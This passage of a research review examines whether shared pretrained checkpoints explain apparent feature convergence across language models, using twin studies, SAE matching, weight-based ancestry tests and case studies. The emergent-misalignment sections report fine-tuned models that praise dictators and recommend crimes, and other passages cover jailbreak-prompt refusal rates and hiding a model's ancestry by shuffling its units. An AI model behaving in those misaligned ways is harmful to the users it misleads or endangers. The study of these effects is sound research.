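Cui and colleagues found a related problem when they removed the previous layer's similarities instead of the input's. They measured how often CKA could distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. The stronger correction raised the success rate from 4% to 78% in the fifth group of layers against one kind of random network, but lowered it from 100% to 42% in the fourth group against another kind. They warn that this correction discards information from all the earlier layers.

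Subtracting inherited matches can also discard features that other models learn independently. If A and B inherited a feature, their match is not evidence of convergence, but models outside their lineage might still learn it. A feature for quotation marks, for example, is probably both inherited and common to nearly every language model, so removing it would eliminate a good candidate for universality.

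We can keep such features by classifying them in two ways, by whether A inherited them and by whether they appear in a model C from an unrelated lineage. C has its own coordinate frame, so we have to match its features by their activity. Continuing the invented example:

| Features in A | Match in C | No match in C |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 420 | 280 |
| New, also in B | 30 | 90 |
| New, not in B | 15 | 165 |

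With a chance floor of 5%, about 35 of the 420 inherited matches are due to chance, so $(420-35)/700=55\%$ of the inherited features have a real counterpart in C. The base model and C must have learned these separately, which is evidence of independent rediscovery, but A and B count as one observation here. The 280 inherited features without a match may be specific to the lineage, although the matching probably missed some that are in C.

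For new features, the comparison is informative only if C has received similar fine-tuning. If C is a base model that has never seen a refusal, we can't tell from its lack of a refusal feature whether refusal training would produce one. Of the 30 new features found in all three models, chance would account for about 6. The others may be features that C acquired in pretraining and the siblings acquired only later.

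### What else can make new features match

Even a perfect correction for inheritance leaves other shared causes of similarity, most obviously the fine-tuning data. Shi, Han and colleagues trained their two siblings on identical data so that only the training method would differ. That was right for their question, but a feature that both siblings acquired could reflect something in that data. Teams that work separately may also use the same public instruction datasets, or answers written by the same chat model. If a new feature is active only on stock phrases that appear in both datasets, the data is the likely explanation.

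The checkpoint can also affect what the siblings learn after they branch. A small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the activation on token $t$ by approximately

$$d(t)\approx J(t)\,\Delta\theta$$

where $J(t)$ records how sensitive the activation is to each weight. Both siblings start with the same $J(t)$. If the checkpoint makes activations much easier to move in some directions than in others, even unrelated weight changes will move both siblings mostly in those directions.

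In a toy case with two weights and two activation entries, the weights change by $(1,\,1)$ in A and $(1,\,-1)$ in B, which are perpendicular. If the first entry is three times as sensitive as the second, the activations change by $(3,\,1)$ and $(3,\,-1)$, with a cosine of 0.8. If both of B's weights had moved the opposite way, the cosine would have been −0.8. The average cosine over many unrelated changes is therefore near zero, but CKA would be high because it ignores signs. A researcher who compares changes should look at both measures.

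We can estimate this effect without training by adding different small random noise to the weights of separate copies of the base model and comparing the resulting changes in activations. Any similarity above the chance floor must come from the checkpoint. The result is probably an underestimate, because fine-tuning updates, unlike random noise, depend on the current weights, and both siblings start with the same weights.

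## Which training designs separate the two explanations directly?

The most reliable way to separate inheritance from independent rediscovery is to control the models' ancestry before training them. If two base models start from separate random weights, neither can inherit a feature from the other, however noisy the dictionaries are, so there is no inherited similarity to subtract. A statistical correction for models that share a base requires estimating how much of their similarity came from it, and the estimates in the last section varied widely.

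The drawback is cost, because someone has to pretrain more than one base.

### A two-by-two design

Suppose we pretrain two bases on the same text, starting from different random weights. We fine-tune one copy of each on customer-service conversations and another on code, then repeat all four fine-tuning runs with the examples in a different order. This gives eight models and four kinds of pair. The match rates here are invented and already exclude chance matches:

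| Base | Fine-tuning data | What could make features match | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Inheritance, fine-tuning data, background causes | 80% |
| Same | Different | Inheritance, background causes | 70% |
| Different | Same | Fine-tuning data, background causes | 45% |
| Different | Different | Background causes only | 40% |

The background causes are what the two lineages share other than weights, such as their pretraining text, their architecture and the general demands of predicting language. They can lead both lineages to learn the same feature independently during pretraining.

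Sharing a base raises the match rate by 30 points when the fine-tuning data differ and by 35 points when they are the same, so the average inheritance effect is 32.5 points. Sharing fine-tuning data raises the match rate by 5 points when the bases differ and by 10 points when they are the same, so the average data effect is 7.5 points.

The interaction is the difference between the two increases, $35-30=5$ points, so the same data produce more matching features in models that start from the same weights. One possible reason, given earlier, is that a checkpoint makes activations easier to move in some directions than in others. The 5-point increase between different bases is therefore the better estimate of what the data produce on their own.

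The measurement can also produce an interaction. If two SAEs trained on the *same* model match on only 82% of their features, the 80% in the top row is close to the maximum, and the true interaction may be larger. All four kinds of pair also need to be matched the same way, by when their features are active. Decoder cosines would exaggerate the inheritance effect, because only siblings share a coordinate frame.

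We can also use the design to classify individual features. A legal feature that appears in every model from one base and in none from the other probably came from the first base. If it appears only in the models fine-tuned on code, whichever base they started from, those models probably learned it from the code, independently of each other. If it appears in all eight models, the most likely explanation is that both bases learned it during pretraining.

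### Two bases and two instruction datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a two-by-two design to study behaviour instead of features. They fine-tuned two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases in each fine-tuned model, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

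Each model's 32 scores form a vector, so the distance between two vectors shows how differently the models behave:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The gap between the two distances is about three times as large for bases (0.144) as for instruction data (0.047). When Itzhak and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the models into two groups without labels, based on more detailed scores, the groups matched the models' bases with two exceptions.

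But this base effect is not purely inheritance, because OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and pretraining data. The fine-tuning method may also have strengthened the effect, since it trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model, which could have kept each model closer to its starting point. That is probably not the main explanation, because the same pattern appeared in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

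### A twin study of language models

We need several pretraining runs on the same data to separate the effects of a particular run from those of its data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from 75 public base models with a billion weights each, trained on 25 collections of text with three random seeds per collection. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They call two models from the same base monozygotic twins.

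Each model answered 3,212 prompts designed to get around its safety training, 20 times each. An automated judge recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt, and the researchers correlated these rates between models.

Twenty answers give only a noisy estimate of a rate, so even identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues correct for this by estimating each model's reliability, which is how well its rates would correlate with those from a fresh set of 20 answers. If $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two reliabilities, the corrected correlation is

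$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

For example, if both measures have a reliability of 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.76 becomes 0.80 after correction. A similar correction could help when comparing SAE features, where the reliability would be the agreement between two SAEs for the same model.

These are the corrected averages. All the models had the same safety data, so the middle column lists only what else they share:

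| Models compared | Shared before safety training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 text collections | Base model | 0.984 |
| All 25 text collections | Pretraining text | 0.811 |
| All 25 text collections | Neither | 0.779 |
| Full reruns on one collection | Pretraining text, initial weights and data order | 0.844 |
| Partial reruns on the same collection | Pretraining text and initial weights | 0.822 |
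| Partial reruns on the same collection | Pretraining text and data order | 0.822 |
| Partial reruns on the same collection | Pretraining text only | 0.823 |

Sharing a base added 0.173 to the correlation, over five times the 0.032 that sharing pretraining text added. The base effect was between 0.145 and 0.209 in each of the 25 collections. It also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, and after safety training on different data.

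The reruns show that the similarity comes from sharing the trained weights. Repeating a pretraining run with the same initial weights and data order produced models only slightly more alike than two runs with different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. This agrees with Kwok and colleagues' finding that a tiny change at the start of training can make two runs diverge. Here the changes came from small variations in how GPUs calculate and from differences in hardware and software. However, the partial reruns used only two original bases, so they don't show how much the result would vary with others.

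The study measures behaviour, so we can't read 0.811 as the similarity of features in separately trained models. Two models could refuse the same prompts by different means, or have the same refusal feature with slightly different thresholds and disagree on borderline prompts. Part of the raw similarity also comes from the prompts, since some are harder for any model to refuse. After Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of each prompt's components from a subset of the data, the effect of sharing a base rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

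The automated judge often missed refusals, but this doesn't explain the result. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The difference between twins and separately pretrained models was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the judge's labels for the same answers.

To study features with this design, we could train SAEs on the same models and replace the refusal rates with each feature's activation values.

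### How many observations do ten siblings provide?

Ten siblings give close to one observation of pretraining, and we can calculate how close. Suppose we measure the same quantity in $n$ models, each measurement has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

If the models were independent, averaging $n_{\text{eff}}$ of them would give a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

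$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0$, ten models count as ten. With $\rho=1$, they count as one.

We can estimate $\rho$ for one kind of behaviour from the twin study. Chang and colleagues divided the variation in how often models fail to refuse into three parts: 49% from the pretraining text, 32% from the pretraining run and 19% from the order of the safety examples. Among models pretrained on the same text, only the last two parts vary, and siblings share the 32%. Their correlation is therefore $32/(32+19)\approx 0.63$, and ten siblings are worth

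$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.63}\approx 1.5$$

independent models. Adding siblings hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho\approx 1.6$. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the pretraining run's share extends from 16% to 59%.

If the sample includes several independent bases with $m$ fine-tunes each, we replace $n-1$ by $m-1$ in the denominator. This is what ten models are worth in each case:

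| Ten models | $\rho=0.1$ | $\rho=0.63$ | $\rho=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from one base | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Two from each of five bases | 9.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| One from each of ten bases | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The correlation between siblings depends on which feature we measure. It should be close to 1 for an inherited feature that fine-tuning rarely affects, such as the legal feature. For a feature that arises only in fine-tuning, siblings may be nearly independent, so ten of them can be a useful sample.

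Ten models trained from the same base form 45 pairs, and all 45 may match because the base learned one feature. The number of pairs can therefore overstate the amount of independent evidence. Researchers calculating a margin of error should resample whole lineages, not individual models or pairs.

### PolyPythia as a ready-made set of bases

Few researchers can afford to pretrain ten base models, but they can download them. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All fifty runs used the Pile, and the ten at each size differ in both initial weights and data order. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints. The 160-million-weight model has six further runs, three that vary only the data order and three that vary only the initial weights. A researcher could build the two-by-two design from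 two of the fifty runs and pay only for the fine-tuning.

The ten runs at each size reach similar accuracy but often give different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measure agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two models agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If chance agreement is 25%, for instance, two models that agree on 62.5% of questions have a kappa of 0.5. In the two science tests that the paper presents in most detail, kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, around step 1,000 of 143,000. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed. The researchers suspect that the early peak occurred because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers.

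Seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model had sudden jumps in loss during training and finished with unusually low accuracy. A study of features should report results with and without these runs, since a feature missing from a damaged run is weak evidence against universality.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size to follow next-token predictions through training. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

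$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $s$. It is zero when the predictions are identical. They found four phases:

| Training steps | What happens between seeds |
|---|---|
| 0–16 | Predictions stay close to uniform and barely change |
| 16–256 | Predictions converge as the models learn how common each token is |
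| 256–2,000 | Predictions diverge as the models begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Predictions slowly converge again, faster in larger models |

The smallest models never properly converged again and ended about as far apart as they began. All the models improved at prediction throughout, so separately trained models can get better while becoming less alike.

Predictions of common words and function words such as "the" became similar across seeds, while predictions of rare tokens ended up further apart than at the start of training. If features follow the same pattern, separately trained models should match more often on features for common words than on features for rare ones. Fehlauer and colleagues compared only outputs, so this remains to be tested. Given the result for the smallest models, a low match rate between small PolyPythias could also underestimate convergence in larger ones.

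At least one internal mechanism recurs across these runs. Trott found that attention to the previous token emerged at around step 1,000 in nearly every seed at four model sizes. The positions of the attention heads responsible for it varied more, so looking only for the same head in the same layer would miss many real counterparts. Because all the runs used the Pile, they can't show whether models trained on other text would develop the mechanism in the same way.

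### Testing ancestry from the weights

These designs work only if the base models are separate, and developers of released models don't always document where their weights came from. Zhu and colleagues test for shared ancestry by comparing the weights directly. Their null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random weights, and the p-value is the probability of seeing at least as much similarity as they observed if that is true.

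The method relies on the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of each transformer layer that contains thousands of hidden units. Reordering these units and adjusting the connected weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, and ordinary training treats all the units alike. If two models are independent, a copy of one with its units shuffled should therefore be no less similar to the other than the original is. The test makes $T$ shuffled copies and counts the number $k$ that are at least as similar as the original:

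$$p=\frac{1+k}{T+1}$$

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a faster version that can reach much smaller values without shuffling. It finds the best one-to-one matching between the units of the two models, and checks whether unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. If unit $i$ matches unit $\pi(i)$ and there are $h$ units, the rank correlation is

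$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

In a toy layer with five units, suppose that units 3 and 4 have swapped partners and the others match themselves. The squared differences sum to 2, so $r=1-12/120=0.9$. A standard formula converts this to

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}\approx 3.6$$

and a table of the $t$-distribution gives $p\approx 0.02$. With thousands of units, the same correlation would give a vanishingly small p-value. The test then combines the results from all the layers. It resembles Sweeney's self-match rate, but it comes with an exact probability of a false alarm.

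The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about $10^{-307}$. Llama 2 and the original Llama, whose weights are unrelated, had p-values of 0.60 when the test used weights and 0.25 when it used activations. Comparing the models' outputs was unreliable, because Llama 2's predictions are closer to the original Llama's than to those of Code Llama, which was derived from Llama 2.

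Someone can defeat this version and hide a model's ancestry by shuffling its hidden units. The robust version uses the two values that many MLPs calculate for each hidden unit and then multiply. A shuffle must move both values in the same way to preserve the model's behaviour. The test therefore matches units between the two models twice, once with each set of values, and checks whether the matchings agree. They should agree for related models even after shuffling, while for independent models any agreement should be due to chance.

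The robust version also withstood much larger changes. It still detected the connection between Vicuna and Llama 2, the model Vicuna was fine-tuned from, after the researchers replaced each MLP in Vicuna with a new one trained from random weights to imitate it. It also works between models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but on 141 independent pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

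Zhu and colleagues checked for false alarms between very similar models by training two OLMo models with 7 billion weights on the same dataset, with different initial weights and data order. They compared the models after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The standard tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, and the robust test gave 0.809, 0.443, 0.343 and 0.027. The last value is below the usual 0.05 cutoff, though one such result among 16 is unsurprising. But the robust test's p-values fall at every step, and all four come from the same pair of runs, so a comparison later in training would be useful. A much stricter cutoff would avoid such false alarms in practice, because p-values for related models are typically smaller than $10^{-60}$.

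A positive result doesn't always mean that two models share learned features. Two runs that start from identical random weights count as related by this definition, yet the reruns in the twin study behaved almost like separate models. The test also can't distinguish a parent and its fine-tune from two siblings. To calculate inheritance scores for siblings, we would still have to find their base model.

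## Which published findings of convergence does the confound affect?

In the next three cases, the developers have published what each model started from, so we don't need to test the weights for shared ancestry. We can ask how much of each finding that ancestry explains.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training set emergent misalignment.

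Soligo, Turner and colleagues made the claim of convergence in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Haseeb and Tahir's *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Soligo's team found similar directions for misaligned behaviour in separately fine-tuned models and could suppress the behaviour across models. These results don't show that language models in general represent misalignment in the same way, because separately fine-tuned models can share a pretraining run. The two follow-up studies described here both use siblings.

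Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations about extreme sports. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. To find each copy's misalignment direction, they ran it on 50 pairs of responses and subtracted its average activation on the aligned responses from its average on the misaligned ones.

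This method would give siblings similar directions even if they had learned unrelated things. A sibling's misalignment direction, like its activations, is the starting model's version plus whatever fine-tuning added. So a high cosine similarity between siblings' directions is weak evidence that they learned the same thing until we subtract the starting model's direction, which we can calculate by running that model on the same pairs.

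Haseeb and Tahir base their claim on attention heads instead. They put one head's output from a fine-tuned copy into the starting model and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activation towards the misalignment direction. They tested 368 heads in each of three copies, and the same three heads ranked in the top five for every copy. Three random sets of five would share only about $368\times(5/368)^3\approx 0.001$ heads on average, so luck can't explain the overlap.

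The common checkpoint could explain it, though. The copies have the same heads with similar output weights, and some of those heads may affect this direction more than others after almost any fine-tuning. All three directions also came from the same response pairs, which the medical copy generated, and all three training runs used the same random seed. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth copy on harmless medical advice, and ranking its heads in the same way would show whether the three heads are related to misalignment in particular.

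The top heads do contribute to the behaviour. This table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after Haseeb and Tahir replaced five heads' outputs with those of the starting model:

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

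Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the three shared heads' outputs between copies. On average, another copy's heads had 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of the copy's own heads on its preference for misaligned answers. But we would expect heads to be partly interchangeable between copies of the same base model, because the copies' later layers still use the same coordinate frame. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that, because all the copies share a base, they did not test other architectures or independent training seeds.

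### A persona that predates fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compares only the changes that fine-tuning made, so the starting model's own direction isn't counted. The models are three published LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on the same three kinds of advice. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, their changes had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched sets of random LoRA weights. The 0.11 is how much similarity the checkpoint and the method produce by themselves, so fine-tuning did change the three models in similar ways.

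Each training run might still have built the same new structure, or all of them might have drawn on one already in the checkpoint. Nadaf looked for an existing structure by having the original model read the same answers after two different prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Only the prompts differed, so any difference in activations had to come from them.

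For each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. If the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ hold those directions for two subjects, their overlap is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\lVert U_a^{\top}U_b\rVert_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space, and about $4/5120\approx 0.0008$ for random directions in this model. The average was 0.513, so the model represented reckless and careful writers in a similar way across subjects before anyone fine-tuned it on bad advice.

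Two interventions connect this persona subspace to emergent misalignment. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding it to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The second result is strong evidence that a direction already in the checkpoint is enough to produce the behaviour.

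The removal result is harder to interpret. The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so it may have left the model unable to play any bad character. The random subspace is a weak control because Nadaf did not match it to the persona subspace for how much of the activation it carried. Removing the persona subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model may also express misalignment in other ways.

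Nadaf also tried to show that the connection exists from the first training step. A first step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than a first step on the same code in an educational setting. This is weaker evidence, because a first step on harmless chat data pointed even more strongly towards misaligned answers than one on insecure code.

Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruction-tuned model, so it could come from either pretraining or instruction tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for a pretraining origin in another model lineage. They extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints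 could strengthen the same traits in the finished instruction-tuned model. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, so pretraining continued to refine them.

### Would other lineages converge too?

Separately trained models may learn the same structure, which is the best reply to the inheritance explanation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found qualitatively similar results in Apertus-8B, which has different training data, a different tokenizer and a different training recipe. This is good evidence that both lineages learned directions for these traits independently, but it doesn't show that narrow fine-tuning would use those directions in both.

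If emergent misalignment appears in many model families, that would also suggest a general cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but adds that why narrow data has such broad effects is still contested. Nadaf, however, cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which the effect largely failed to reproduce in open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and argues that it may not reflect a stable change in a model's representations.

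The checkpoint also doesn't fully determine how a fine-tuned model behaves. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored fine-tuned models' answers to individual questions for harmfulness. Using only activations from before the narrow fine-tuning, they predicted 20–50% of the variation in these scores. Fine-tuning the same starting model on different narrow datasets produced noticeably different scores.

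Even the predictable part may not come from the checkpoint, since any model would probably give harmful answers to some questions. We could check this by making the same predictions from an unrelated model's activations. If those predictions were just as accurate, the result would reflect the questions rather than inheritance.

To test for general convergence, we would fine-tune several separately pretrained models on the same bad advice, as in the two-by-two design. Their misalignment directions would be in different coordinate frames, so we couldn't compare them by cosine. Instead, we could measure how far fine-tuning moves each of a thousand test prompts along each model's own direction, subtract the movement that harmless advice causes, and correlate the results between models. If models from different lineages agree almost as well as siblings do, the general claim holds. Until someone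 runs this test, the evidence supports the narrower claim that fine-tunes of one Qwen2.5 checkpoint become misaligned at least partly by using a persona that the checkpoint already contained.

### Diffusion and autoregressive models

An autoregressive language model, such as Qwen2.5, predicts one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with corrupted text, often a row of masks, and refines all the positions over many steps. Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B are both diffusion models, but Dream-7B's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, while LLaDA-8B's developers started from random weights.

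Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared these three models in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. They calculated the cosine between the activations at each pair of neighbouring layers, averaged over tokens, to measure how much each layer changes the activation's direction.

Dream's profile closely follows Qwen2.5's, but LLaDA has a plateau that neither of them has. Its first 13 layers change the activation very little, with cosines above 0.95. This suggests that the training objective substantially affects how a language model organises its computation, though we might conclude otherwise from Dream and Qwen2.5 alone.

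Goel and colleagues then made each model skip the layers with the highest cosines, never two in a row. These are the shares of the original scores that the models kept, averaged here over two mathematics tests and two coding tests:

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| 4 | 93% | 29% | 65% | 43% |
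| 6 | 92% | 4% | 17% | 5% |

With four or more layers missing, the instruction-tuned version of Dream did no better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By this measure, Dream still works much like the autoregressive model it came from. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training partly restructured Dream, because its base version did better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same test, but the instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison.

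Inheritance is a natural explanation for the resemblance, but the shared architecture alone could also produce a similar profile, since Dream had to keep most of Qwen2.5's architecture to use its weights. Comparing Dream with LLaDA can't separate the two explanations, because the models differ in size, number of layers and training data as well as starting weights. LLaDA is also the only diffusion model in the study trained from scratch, so its plateau may not be typical of such models.

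We also can't tell from the profiles whether the models share features. Rotating Qwen2.5's whole activation space would leave its profile unchanged, and two models with quite different features could have similar profiles by chance.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, did compare features. They trained SAEs on Dream, LLaDA and two much smaller diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD:

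| Pair | Loss function | Average feature similarity |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM and SEDD | Different | 0.08 |
| MDLM and LLaDA | Same type | 0.15 |
| MDLM and Dream | Same type | 0.23 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the loss function shapes features more than the architecture does, because MDLM and SEDD have a low similarity score despite sharing an architecture and training data. Three pairs are not enough to establish this. MDLM and SEDD are the only pair with different loss functions, but they are also the only pair without a large model, so model size could explain their low score.

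If Dream had inherited features that are typical of autoregressive models, we might expect MDLM to match LLaDA better than it matches Dream, but it matches Dream better. This is only weak evidence against inheritance. The models' activations have different widths, so the scores depend on how the comparison puts their features into a common space, and we would need to know what each pair would score by chance to interpret a difference of 0.08. The study covers only diffusion models, so it can't show how many of Dream's features match those of Qwen2.5.

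Zhou and colleagues also tracked when features become active as each model generates text. In Dream, features for sentiment, topic and style emerged only in the last quarter of generation. In LLaDA's deepest tested layer, about 72% of the increase in sentiment features came in the first eighth. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream's features emerge late because of its autoregressive starting weights, which is plausible but untested.

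The deciding experiment would be to train Dream's architecture from random weights, with the same data and diffusion objective. If the new model's profile looked like LLaDA's, Dream must have inherited its resemblance to Qwen2.5. If it looked like Qwen2.5's, the architecture or the data would better explain the resemblance.

A test that needs much less compute is to take a dictionary trained on Dream, such as one from DLM-Scope, and calculate inheritance scores by running Qwen2.5's activations on unmasked text through it. High scores would show that Dream inherited those features. Low scores would be harder to interpret, because Dream can use the text on both sides of a token, while Qwen2.5 can use only the text before it.

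### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) studied nine such models and their base models. Four were trained with reinforcement learning, four were distilled from a stronger model's written solutions, and one, QwQ-32B, was trained first on written solutions and then with reinforcement learning.

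Venhoff and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model *when* to use kinds of reasoning that its base model already had. To test this, they try to turn the base model into the reasoning model:

1. They train a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It has only 5–15 features, which stand for kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking.
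2. For each feature, they train a vector that they can add to the base model's activations to produce that kind of step. Training rewards the vector for making the base model predict the reasoning model's next token at points where the two models disagree.
3. The base model then solves new problems while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Whenever they disagree about the next token, the SAE identifies the most active feature, and the matching vector steers the base model.

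The small SAE avoids much of the instability described earlier. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one with different random seeds, 93.3% of its features matched on average.

They measure success by the fraction of the accuracy gap that steering closes:

$$\frac{\text{steered base}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}$$

For example, Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, its steered version solved 95.5%, and the reasoning model ORZ-32B solved 97.2%. Steering therefore closed $26.0/27.7\approx 94\%$ of the gap. Across three sets of problems, steering closed an average of about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their individual results average about 8% for the four distilled models, and 11% if we include QwQ.

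The most useful comparison for our purposes is between three siblings, all of which started from Qwen2.5-32B:

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The sibling models have the same base and similar final accuracy, so the base model can't explain why steering works so much better for ORZ-32B. The difference must come from their training after the shared base, or from how well the steering method suits each model.

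Venhoff and colleagues want to know what reasoning training adds to a base model, and inheritance is their finding, not a confound. Removing everything the base already had would remove that result. The shared base would be a confound if someone had found features for backtracking in ORZ-32B and QwQ-32B and concluded that reasoning training makes models converge on backtracking. A partial correlation would then be a sensible way to remove it.

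It is less certain that the base model had these kinds of reasoning. Training adjusts the vectors to imitate the reasoning model, so they could supply something that the base lacked. They can't be supplying everything, because a handful of vectors, applied to only 5–12% of tokens, could hardly contain the solutions. Control experiments on two of the models support this. Steering with a randomly chosen feature's vector closed only 20–28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method, and steering with random vectors made the base model worse. These results show that the choice of vectors matters, but not that the base model uses the same directions when it reasons without help. We could test that by ablating those directions in the base model and checking whether its unaided accuracy falls.

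The low recovery for distilled models is also hard to interpret. Distillation may have taught them new kinds of reasoning, or the vectors may have failed to reproduce old ones, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. A change of coordinate frame is an unlikely cause. In Sweeney's experiments, every activation entry of the 1.5B distilled model still matched the same-numbered entry in its parent, yet steering that parent recovered essentially none of the gap. So two models can share a coordinate frame and still differ in ways that this kind of steering can't make up for.

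The distilled models also learned by a different method and from another model's reasoning instead of their own attempts. To separate the effects of these two differences, we could fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on solutions written by ORZ-32B and repeat the steering experiment. If steering closed most of the gap, the source of the solutions would matter more than the training method.

The title's claim about base models in general is broader than the evidence, because all four models trained by reinforcement learning started from Qwen2.5 bases. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have included an unusual number of worked solutions, in which case models trained from other bases might inherit less. Applying reinforcement learning to other developers' base models would test this.

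### When ancestry reverses a conclusion

The confound can reverse a conclusion when researchers use the similarity of models that share a pretrained checkpoint as evidence that some other factor makes no difference. Dream and Qwen2.5 could look alike even if diffusion training from random weights would produce a very different model, so researchers can't conclude from their similarity that the training objective is unimportant. A single separately trained model can cast doubt on that conclusion, but establishing that the objective matters requires a controlled experiment.

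If researchers have compared the changes from fine-tuning, or shown by intervention that a shared direction affects behaviour, the confound only narrows their conclusion. The emergent-misalignment results meet this standard for one checkpoint. The shared direction is still real, but the models' common ancestry limits which models we can generalise to. It also changes the explanation from several models learning the same direction independently to several training runs using a direction the models inherited.

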